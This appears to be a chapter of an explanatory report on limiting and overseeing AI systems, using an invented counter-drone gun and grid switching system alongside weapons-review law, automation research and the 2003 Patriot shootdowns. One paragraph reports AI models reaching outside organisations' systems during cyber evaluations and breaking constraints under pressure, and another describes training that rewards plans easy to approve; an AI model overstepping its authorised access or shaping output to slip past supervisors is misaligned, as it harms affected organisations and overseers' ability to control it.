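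The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Another UN transcript records Türkiye's statement that it does not read the report's references to control and human judgment as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, limits that a commander sets beforehand could provide much of the control the report calls for.

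The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement," while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Until the experts finish, the limits on area, duration and targets remain proposals, and only existing law binds states.

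### Conditions in weapons reviews

Existing law already requires a review in which states can limit how a new weapon is used. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states that have joined the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances." The draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) uses the same phrase. Reviewers can approve a weapon that would be prohibited in only some circumstances, on condition that nobody uses it in those circumstances, but no condition can make a weapon lawful if its use would be prohibited in all of them.

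Suppose a review of the counter-drone gun finds that the classifier confuses drones with light aircraft that fly low and head-on. The reviewers could approve the gun for remote bases and forbid its use wherever such aircraft are likely to appear. This condition must then be included in the manual, the training and the local commander's orders, as well as the lawyers' file. If it doesn't reach the people using the gun, the gun will still be approved but the aircraft won't be protected.

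Outsiders can seldom check any of this. The GGE's draft only encourages states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also calls for a new review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has. Retraining a classifier would call for a new review, but moving an unmodified gun from a desert to the edge of an airfield apparently would not, though the move may matter more.

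### Advisory use and automatic fallback in infrastructure

A grid company can enforce limits on AI more tightly than an army in the field because it owns the network the AI connects to. Much of the relevant advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is non-binding guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

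CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly. They also favour designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the network. Their example is a system with read-only access that predicts when machines will need maintenance. Engineers monitor its predictions for statistical outliers and log its inputs and outputs. A wrong prediction may lead someone to service a healthy pump or neglect a failing one, but the system cannot operate the pump.

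Advisory-only use lies on the border between restricted employment and reduced autonomy. The maintenance system never had authority over equipment, so a one-way connection leaves its functions intact and only ensures that it remains advisory. In the grid switching system, however, the breakers operate as soon as a dispatcher approves a sequence. A one-way connection would reduce this system's autonomy, because it could only display the sequence and the dispatcher would have to enter each command by hand.

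CISA also recommends automatic fallback. The operator sets performance and safety thresholds in advance, and when the AI system's output falls below them, conventional automation or manual control takes over. A power grid company, for instance, might compare the AI system's predicted line loads with its own meter readings. If the two differ by more than 5% for a minute, the system stops making proposals and the dispatchers go back to their standard switching plans.

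Fallback responds only to what someone has chosen to measure. A proposal that would electrocute a repair crew could still contain perfect predictions of line loads and so never cross the 5% threshold. The older method must also still work. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, and a company that has stopped practising its standard plans cannot count on them as a fallback. Suppliers' products can also make fallback harder, since some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. The guidance therefore advises buyers to specify in the contract when they may switch off the AI features.

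### How tests set the bounds

The people responsible use tests to decide where to set a limit. Engineers vary the conditions, record the errors in each, and allow the system to work only in conditions where errors are rare enough and they have run enough trials. The gun's errors with low, head-on aircraft are a reason to exclude the directions from which aircraft approach the base that way.

Restricting the conditions of use lets the same number of trials give stronger evidence, because more of them can be run in each permitted condition. As the section on risk acceptance showed, 300 light aircraft labelled correctly in a row put an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. If those passes are spread evenly over three kinds of weather and four directions, each of the twelve combinations gets only 25, and the bound for any one combination is about 12%. A base that needs the gun only in clear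 weather and in one direction can have all 300 passes flown in those conditions, and if all are labelled correctly, the bound there is about 1%.

For infrastructure, CISA recommends trying the system first on test equipment, then on more realistic setups with real hardware, and only then in live operation. Test results can also become outdated, because a model can become less accurate when the process around it changes. If a new wind farm alters the flow of power, for example, last year's limits may be too loose.

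These limits depend on engineers being able to describe the conditions in advance. They mostly can for a gun or a pump, but it is much harder for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and keep a memory of earlier work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one called Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight."

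Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether tests can support such promises. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices, extracted eight assumptions on which the practices rest, and argue that agentic systems weaken all eight. One assumption is about the human supervisor. The other seven are about the system itself:

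- **Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class.** In one of the paper's scenarios, a system proposes to reassign two military units. One is a maintenance unit that would move between support areas. The other protects the main force, which would lose its screen an hour before it commits to action. A tester who files both under "unit reassignment" might examine only the harmless one.
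- **Testers know the inputs.** An agent that decides for itself which sensors or databases to consult creates part of its own test conditions.
- **The system's connections are fixed.** Agents can gain new tools, or hand work to new sub-agents, after the system has been certified.
- **Repeated trials sample one stable process.** Each step affects the next, so small early differences grow, and two staffs with the same problem can get different plans although neither has made a mistake.
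- **Evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system.** A system with a memory can behave differently next month while its software version stays the same.
- **The objective stays fixed.** When a system reorders priorities, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the output can look the same in both cases.
- **The whole behaves as its parts suggest.** Three sub-agents can produce sound plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance that each assume different positions for the same troops.

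A programme can therefore complete every required test and still have little evidence of how the system will behave in a real headquarters. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and test methods. They ran no experiments of their own, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have solved some of the problems.

Their first remedy is a form of restricted employment, a "bounded mission envelope," in which people trust the agent only for a defined role and context. Tests might support a claim that an agent can propose supply routes for one brigade within a given region, but not a claim that it is good at planning in general. Developers of self-driving cars similarly declare the roads, weather and speeds for which a car is designed, then sample scenarios within those limits. Richard and colleagues caution that a battlefield is hard to describe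 this way because an enemy is trying to change it. Agentic command systems thus need firm bounds more than the gun does, but there is less evidence for setting them.

### How limits fail

Even a well-chosen limit tends to loosen over time. After a year without accidents, the commander may ask to open the blocked sector because drones have started to come from that side. The good record is no evidence of how safely the gun would handle aircraft there, because the sector was closed all year. The ICRC sees a similar trend across armed forces, which are developing loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) and widening the range of targets and situations in which autonomous weapons may operate. A physical stop slows this process because somebody has to unbolt it, and an expiry date forces a fresh decision, but a determined commander can still loosen the limit.

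Adversaries can also exploit limits. If the gun cannot fire towards the airfield, an observant enemy will send drones from that direction. If it stands down whenever its data link fails, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link. The ICRC also lists hacking and spoofing (false signals that imitate real ones) as threats, and considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime for such reasons. Spoofing can defeat an area limit that relies on satellite navigation, but not a mechanical stop. The gap that the stop leaves still needs another defence, such as a second gun on the far side of the base.

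An AI system may also go beyond its authorised scope. The gun's classifier can hardly do so, because it only produces a label, but an agent with access to other software has more opportunity to. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the systems of outside organisations during cyber evaluations. Richard and colleagues regard these incidents as symptoms of ad hoc testing, and also cite benchmark results in which many leading models broke constraints when put under pressure. A written instruction to stay within bounds is therefore weak protection. In their scenario of the two units, the system can use whatever authority its tools provide, whether or not a commander approved it. The limit has to be built into the tools, so that a planning agent has no account for issuing orders and a grid agent has no connection to the breakers.

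These limits have a major advantage over oversight because they don't need a vigilant operator. The mechanical stop works even at four in the morning with a trainee in the cabin. People still have to choose the sector, inspect the bolts and notice when the airfield changes its hours, but they can do this when no drone is approaching, and a colleague can check the result.

A limit can also reduce risk when the classifier's error rate is unknown. If 200 light aircraft come within range each year and the blocked sector keeps 190 of them out of the line of fire, the expected number of accidents falls by 95%, provided the other ten are no harder to recognise than the rest. The limit does not make the gun any less dangerous to those ten.

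## Reduced autonomy: which decisions are taken back

Limiting the gun to one sector does not protect the light aircraft that still fly into that sector. To protect them, the base can reduce the gun's autonomy by giving a person some of the jobs it does between spotting an object and firing at it. The accidents that the person can prevent depend on which jobs they take over.

### Four stages of work

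Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that can be automated into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For decisions, the model uses a ten-step scale that dates from the 1970s. At the bottom, the person does everything. Further up, the machine lists the options, narrows them down, or recommends one. The next two steps correspond to a human in the loop, who must approve an action before the machine takes it, and a human on the loop, who has a limited time to veto it. At the top, the machine acts without asking and may not report what it did.

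As delivered, the two invented systems look like this:

| Stage | Counter-drone gun | Grid switching system |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar and cameras find and track objects | The system reads grid measurements and the database of repair crews |
| Analysing it | The classifier labels each object | The system works out which lines are overloaded |
| Deciding | The gun selects anything labelled "drone", and the operator can object | The system proposes one switching sequence, and a dispatcher approves or rejects it |
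| Acting | The gun aims and fires | The breakers open and close by remote control |

An order to reduce the gun's autonomy could mean at least three things:

- **The operator approves each shot.** The machine still finds, labels and selects the target, and waits for a yes.
- **The operator selects the target.** The screen shows several labelled objects, and the gun aims at the one the operator picks.
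- **The operator identifies the object.** The gun tracks it and shows a camera picture without a label, and the operator works out what it is.

The gun's known fault, mislabelling light aircraft, is in the analysis stage. If an operator only approves shots, the fault remains, but the operator can catch a wrong label before the gun fires. If the operator identifies the objects by eye instead, the classifier's errors are replaced by the operator's, and identification takes longer. At eight seconds per object, identifying six objects would take 48 of the 50 seconds that a drone needs to cover its last 1,500 metres.

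The grid system has two faults that need different treatment. Overloading a neighbouring line is a bad decision based on correct data, and a dispatcher who plans the switching sequence by hand can avoid it. But planning by hand does not protect a repair crew that is missing from the database if the dispatcher relies on the same database. To protect the crew, the company has to take back part of the information stage, for instance by having dispatchers telephone crews before switching anything. The system has a human in the loop before and after either change, so describing it that way doesn't show which fault the company has addressed.

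Some practitioners have stopped ranking whole systems by level for a similar reason. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite an American aviation working group that looked at how airlines tell pilots to use automation. Several airlines had started with a strict hierarchy of levels but abandoned it after some experience, because pilots can switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer on and off in combinations that don't fit a single ranking. A pilot ordered to "go down one level" would have to guess which of them to switch off. The base commander's order should likewise name the job the operator is to take over.

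### Decisions that should stay with people

Besides error rates, the moral weight of a decision is a reason to leave it to a person. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues propose that people should make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made. For example, a guided torpedo hits a ship that somebody chose before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound has more room for interpretation, and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates carrying out a decision from making one, and leave the distinction to expert judgement.

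The counter-drone gun resembles the uncrewed boat. The commander has decided that the gun may shoot at drones, but the classifier determines what counts as one. Labelling is the step that matters most to the pilot of a light aircraft, who could be shot at if the classifier mistakes the aircraft for a drone, even though it looks like a technical step that a base could safely leave to software. This suggests that the case for the third version of reduced autonomy, in which the operator identifies the object, is stronger than the delay it adds would imply.

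The same work traces the military demand for autonomous machines to jammed radio links, attacks too fast for people to respond to, and swarms with more drones than operators. These reasons still apply when a risk evaluation goes badly. If a base has people identify targets instead of the gun, it needs a camera link that works under jamming and enough people to watch the pictures.

### The price on ordinary days and the benefit on bad ones

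The usual case for leaving more work with people is that they cope better when the machine fails. The drawback is slower or poorer work when the machine functions properly. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. A higher degree of automation is supposed to improve the joint performance of people and machine and leave people with less to do while the automation works, but performance suffers more when it fails.

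Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations. These range from −1, when the measure always fell as automation increased, to +1, when it always rose. A fall is worse for performance and situation awareness but better for workload.

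| Outcome as automation increases | Average correlation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness (people's grasp of what is going on) | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 | 12 |

Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two, and showed no relation to it in four. The analysts found no middle degree of automation that brought the benefits without the drawbacks.

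Six of the experiments compared a machine that only analyses information with one that also selects an action. In these, the trade-off was much steeper, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people become less familiar with the situation when they no longer choose the action themselves. For the grid company, this favours a system that shows the overloads and leaves the dispatcher to work out the switching.

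The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, and both came from a team that included two co-authors of the meta-analysis. The correlations also reflect how consistently the results pointed one way, not how large the differences were, so nobody can convert −0.34 into a number of missed overloads.

Another problem with applying the figures to the gun is that "breakdown" in the second row means the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the job by hand. A classifier that labels a light aircraft "drone" is still running, and the operator may not know that anything is wrong. The meta-analysis counted under "situation awareness" the cases where people followed bad advice, and there the average correlation was weaker and the results less consistent. The grid company can therefore learn more from it about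 crashes of its AI system than about bad proposals.

### Nuclear crews who did not show the trade-off

In their critique of levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of those 18 experiments used participants other than students, and the results of those four gave the theory little support. Airline pilots performed better with more automation while it worked. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and military personnel planning drone routes, a job new to them, did worse in routine work as the automation increased.

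Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which imitates a whole power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with software that did progressively more of the work. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

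Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the predicted trade-off, because a valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the software supporting the crew kept working. They saw no reason for good software to make a crew worse at handling a stuck valve, and thought it might well help. A proper test would have had the software crash or recommend a wrong step. They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. To test situation awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings mattered, when they should have asked what the readings were at that moment. The operators' own ratings of how far the software had left them out of the loop did fit the predicted trade-off.

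Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work.

The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it means both sides can be right about different events. If a storm knocks out a power line while the grid company's AI system is working well, the dispatcher is in the same position as the nuclear crews, and more automation may help. If instead the system proposes a sequence that would electrocute someone, the automation has failed, and a dispatcher who is used to accepting its proposals is in a worse position than one who plans by hand. A trial that simulates only storms would miss this, so the company also has to simulate bad proposals before it can conclude that its dispatchers are good overseers.

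Expertise may explain the rest of the difference. A student with a few hours of practice has little to fall back on when the automation fails, whereas a licensed crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the same room. The experiment can't separate these influences. But if expertise protected the crews, a power company that automates its control room needs to know whether its operators will keep that expertise.

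### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to think that it won't last by itself. Writing about industrial plants and aircraft, she argued that designers automate because they regard people as unreliable, and that they automate the tasks they know how to automate. The tasks left to the operator tend to be those that were too difficult or too unusual to program. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

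People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for much more than half an hour when hardly anything happens on it. Checking the machine's decisions is no easier. If the company bought the system because it considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, a person can't practically verify each decision as it is made.

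Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because it happens when something unusual has gone wrong. But skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent two years watching a machine may be no more skilled than a beginner when taking over. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build, and someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge described operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

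The problem gets worse with each generation of dispatchers. The first to supervise the grid system will have spent years planning switching by hand, so they can recognise a strange proposal. Their successors will have learned the job by approving proposals. A trial in the system's first year would measure only the first group's performance, so the company might count their skill as a safeguard even though it will be lost when they retire. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

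Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, reasoning and calls to other software faster than anyone can read them, so its supervisor resorts to shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

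They also describe a danger that comes from training AI systems on human feedback, as developers often do. If a tired supervisor approves anything that reads smoothly, and the developer treats the approvals as a sign of quality, training will favour plans that are easy to approve. The supervisor then has even less reason to look closely. The chemical plants Bainbridge discussed in 1983 did not pose this danger, because their behaviour did not change according to what their operators overlooked.

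This position paper presents the loop as a possibility, and some of its evidence on fading skills comes from settings unlike control rooms. That evidence includes programmers' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a result for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that is already running. That explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't establish that people can't learn to do it.

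Van Diggelen and colleagues expect operators to get better at predicting a system's responses as they become familiar with it, which should improve their control. But a dispatcher may learn exactly which substations the software handles badly while forgetting how to plan a sequence without it. The dispatcher might then notice an error but be unable to do anything about it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and sometimes record their own decision before they see the machine's. The grid company could have each dispatcher plan one shift in ten by hand. Those shifts would be slower, and slightly riskier because the automation is supposed to do better on ordinary days. But the company would find out early if its dispatchers could no longer do the job by hand.

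### Adaptive automation and the question of who is in charge

A fixed division of work between operator and machine suits some moments better than others. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of the known losses of efficiency, performance and safety to designers fixing the type and level of automation in advance. Adaptive automation changes the division during use, giving the machine more work when the operator is busy and returning it when the operator's workload falls.

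For the counter-drone gun, this could mean that the operator approves every shot while one or two drones are in range, but the gun fires unless the operator stops it once there are five. Designers can tie the switch to an event such as the arrival of the fifth drone, to the operator's performance, or to physical signs of strain such as heart rate. They can also let the operator decide when to switch, which is often called adaptable automation. In principle, switching between the two modes addresses both of Bainbridge's worries, because the operator gets regular practice on quiet days and doesn't face an impossible workload alone on busy ones.

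Unfortunately, the switch also changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates over a strange shape, the gun holds fire when two drones are in range but can shoot when there are five. An operator who hasn't noticed the change will believe that a light aircraft is safe as long as nobody presses the button. This mistake, known as mode confusion, is especially likely here because the gun changes mode just when the operator has the most to look at.

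Returning work to the operator also causes problems. Schraagen notes that sudden transfers of control can lead to "automation surprises", in which people don't understand what the machine is doing or why. A machine may also hand over control because conditions have become too difficult for it, as can happen with a self-driving car in bad weather, and those conditions are often difficult for people too. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. They agree that the division of work should be able to change with circumstances, but the person must have enough time and information to take over, or they will be blamed for a fault in the design.

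An operator who switches the gun's mode personally knows that it has changed, but has one more task at a busy time. If the gun switches by itself, it should give a signal nobody can miss, and it shouldn't switch back and forth each time a drone enters or leaves range. The risk analyst must then assess three situations: the gun waiting for approval, the gun firing unless stopped, and the seconds between them. Testing each mode separately, with operators who know which one they are in, leaves out the case that worries people most, in which the gun changes mode and the operator doesn't know which one it is in.

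### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects, and its software labels them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Depending on the mode, either the crew decides whether to fire at each target or the system fires by itself.

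On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software labelled it an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. A British inquiry found that the criteria for this label were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery sent an electronic identification request, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew also lacked a full picture of the air traffic because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

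This battery had a human in the loop. The crew made the decision, but they had little to go on beyond the information the machine had gathered and analysed. According to the inquiry, they were fully trained, but their training had focused on general types of threat and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. A crew that doubted the label could reasonably have waited, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

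The other shootdown came ten days later. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has reconstructed how it happened. After the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their launchers on standby so that somebody had to make them ready before they could fire. On 2 April, what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, and a headquarters ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The order was meant only to prepare for a shot, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile. The Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

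Keeping the launchers on standby was a form of reduced autonomy, adopted in a hurry after a fatal accident. It meant that a person had to act before the system could fire. But this only worked if everyone knew that in automatic mode this action was the last step before firing, and the people involved apparently thought one more step remained.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its review of Patriot's performance in 2005. Patriot had done well against its intended targets, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same war, and the Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for those conditions. The software could have been right about nearly all of those flights and still made two fatal errors, a rate of about one in 20,000. The Army had prepared for a mass missile attack, in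 which a slow crew would be the greater danger.

The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended better electronic identification and better links between air-defence units. Those links matter as much as the extra control, because they give operators a wider air picture against which to check the system's label. With extra control alone, operators would have no more evidence than those who fired on the Tornado had.

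John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the Army since its early days, studied the crews after the war. He found that the Army had automated control of the battery without thinking enough about what the operators would still have to do, and had then trained them mostly in routine drills. Their remaining job was to recognise the rare cases in which the system was wrong, but the drills did not teach this because the system was always right in them. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, a fully automated system. Switching to a mode that requires the crew's approval does not change this if they approve whatever the software selects.

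In 2017, Hawley was still critical of Patriot training. He proposed crews with deeper expertise, who practise on unusual situations and stay in the job long enough to become good at it. That is more expensive than an approval step, and an army that moves its soldiers to new posts every few years has to keep paying for it.

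## Comparing the options in numbers

An operator who approves every shot can stop a bad one, but can also stop a good one, and takes time over both. An evaluator can weigh these effects against each other with six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the counter-drone gun |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | Machine's error rate | Share of the objects labelled "drone" that are really light aircraft |
| *d* | Catch rate | Share of those aircraft that the operator spares in time |
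| *f* | False override rate | Share of real drones at which the operator wrongly holds fire |
| *H* | Harm of an uncaught error | Harm from firing at a light aircraft, averaged over hits and misses |
| *B* | Harm of blocking a correct action | Harm from a drone that gets through, averaged over all drones |
| *L* | Cost of delay per decision | Harm from drones that get through because the operator took time to look |

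Without an operator, the expected harm per decision is *e·H*. With one, the errors that the operator misses still do harm, some correct actions don't happen, and every decision takes longer. The expected harm is then *e*·(1 − *d*)·*H* + (1 − *e*)·*f·B* + *L*, so oversight lowers it only if

*e·d·H* > (1 − *e*)·*f·B* + *L*

The left side is the harm that the operator prevents, and the right side is the harm that the operator adds.

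Suppose, for illustration, that the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the operator catches half of its errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions, and delay does no harm. Out of 1,000 objects the machine labels "drone", 980 are drones and 20 are light aircraft. The operator spares ten of the aircraft but also lets 49 of the drones through, so oversight is worthwhile only if firing at one aircraft is at least 4.9 times as bad as missing one drone. If the operator catches only a fifth of the errors, they spare four aircraft and still let 49 drones through, so firing at an aircraft has to be over 12 times as bad as missing a drone.

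Delay raises the required ratio further. If the time spent looking adds 2% of the harm one drone would cause to each decision, the ratio in the first case rises from 4.9 to 6.9. In the control room an extra minute usually does little harm, so *L* is close to zero unless several lines are overloaded.

### The same gun at a quiet base and a busy one

The error rate in this comparison depends on the traffic as well as the classifier. Suppose the classifier mislabels one light aircraft in a hundred, and 200 come within range each year. That produces two false "drone" labels a year. If 100 drones also arrive, about 2% of the "drone" labels are wrong, as in the example above. With 1,000 drones a year, only 0.2% are wrong, and the approval step is worthwhile only if firing at an aircraft is at least 50 times as bad as missing a drone. With ten drones a year, one label in six is wrong, and approval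 is worthwhile even if firing at an aircraft is only half as bad as missing a drone.

The Patriot crews in Iraq were in a position like the quiet base's but had trained for the busy one.

An evaluator can also apply the inequality separately to different kinds of decision. If the gun's errors are concentrated among objects that fly low and head-on, perhaps 30% of the "drone" labels in that group are wrong, compared with 0.1% of the rest. With the same operator, requiring approval is the better option in the first group once an aircraft is worth about a quarter of a drone, but in the second group only once an aircraft is worth about 100 drones. The base could therefore require approval for low, head-on objects and let the gun fire at everything else unless the operator stops it. The radar can sort objects by height and heading, so the sorting doesn't depend on the classifier's label. However,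 the gun would then have two modes, which the operator might confuse.

### What the inequality leaves out

An approval step can only catch errors that reach the operator. If the classifier mislabels a drone as a bird, the operator gets no firing request to reject. The inequality leaves out these silent errors, which may be the more common kind.

It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed, though both change with workload, practice and the addition of a second reviewer. They may depend on *e* too, since people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. The machine's errors are also not a random sample of objects. A low, head-on aircraft that confuses the classifier may confuse a person as well, so a catch rate measured on clear pictures of aircraft will be too high.

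Another problem is that *H* and *B* put pilots, soldiers and equipment on a single scale. An average also hides the difference between ten small accidents and one that kills ten people. Many organisations would pay extra to avoid the second, and the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E partly reflect that. The inequality also leaves out accountability, so a state that wants a human decision behind every use of force can reject its result. It leaves out what an organisation learns from overrides as well. If an operator spares one aircraft and reports it, the supplier may correct a fault that would have endangered others.

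These omissions don't all bias the result in the same direction. The inequality is still useful because using it requires the evaluator to write down a figure for *f*, which safety files seldom contain, and shows how much the result depends on *d*.

### How process engineers credit an operator

Engineers in the chemical industry have had to estimate *d* for decades. Many use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), in which they estimate how often something will go wrong, multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard fails, and compare the result with a tolerable frequency. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), some of LOPA's originators needed it as a defence against early standards that would have required automatic safety functions at plants with other adequate safeguards. Engineers now mostly use it to decide whether an automatic function is necessary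 and the right way to reduce the risk.

One of the safeguards may be an operator who responds to an alarm. The conference paper *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether an operator's response qualifies for one "credit", meaning a failure probability of 0.1, which reduces risk tenfold. The tool compares the time available with the time the operator needs to decide and act. It does not cover two credits, which would be a hundredfold reduction.

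Companies don't all follow this convention. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give alarms no credit and others allow a factor of up to 100. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* attributes the disagreement to the inherent unreliability of human behaviour, because an operator has to respond manually, whereas a relief valve opens automatically. Even the tenfold credit may be too high. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies that claim it do enough to ensure that the operator and the alarm together succeed 90% of the time.

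The convention makes the grid company's position look much worse than it did in the section on risk acceptance. There, the dispatcher was the only check and had to catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous sequences to reduce deaths from one in ten years to one in 10,000 years. With one credit for the dispatcher, the estimate improves only to one death in 100 years. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from something else, such as padlocks on open disconnect switches. A dispatcher who relies on the AI system's own database earns no credit for the hazard of a repair crew missing from it, because that check isn't independent.

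The gun's operator, who has less than a minute to respond, would probably earn none either. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a post on The Petro Solutions' engineering blog, gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum response time for an operator who can act from the control room, and more for one who has to walk to the equipment. It adds that the safeguard may be invalid if the operator is busy with other critical work, such as unloading a tanker.

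There are two further reasons for caution. First, the tenfold credit applies to operators responding to an alarm, but a bad switching sequence looks like a good one on the screen, so the operator has to discover the problem without a signal. Second, LOPA counts only accidents, so *f* drops out. That is reasonable when an unnecessary response only shuts down a plant and costs money, but in the gun's case it lets a drone through.

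### SPAR-H and its successor

Nuclear engineers estimate human error in more detail. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies the base probability by a factor for each condition, such as 10 if the time for a diagnosis is barely adequate and 2 if stress is high. Under both conditions, the probability of a diagnosis error is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, so the operator would fail to diagnose the problem correctly one time in five.

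Poor displays add another factor of 10, which would bring the product to 2, but a probability cannot exceed 1. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable. With a base probability *p* and a combined factor *F*, the corrected probability is *pF* / (*p*(*F* − 1) + 1), which here gives 0.67. A gun operator with seconds to decide and only a red symbol to look at would fit these conditions fairly well. If the time is plainly inadequate, the method sets the probability of failure at 1, regardless of the other factors.

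The NRC is exploring a move to IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method it developed in 2019. Hunter, Pan and colleagues work through an example in *Base Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Human Failure Event Application*, in which a pressurised-water reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators. The crew must then start emergency water injection and open relief valves to carry heat away from the core. The NRC's existing models put the probability that a crew fails to do this in time at 0.02. The models apply this industry average to every reactor of this type in almost every scenario.

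The newer method divides the task into mental and physical steps and asks how each could fail:

| Step | Probability of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 0.003 | Base value of 0.0001, raised because two sets of signals compete for attention |
| Understanding it | 0.001 | Base value, since crews train for this event and have good instruments |
| Deciding what to do | Not counted | The procedure prescribes the action |
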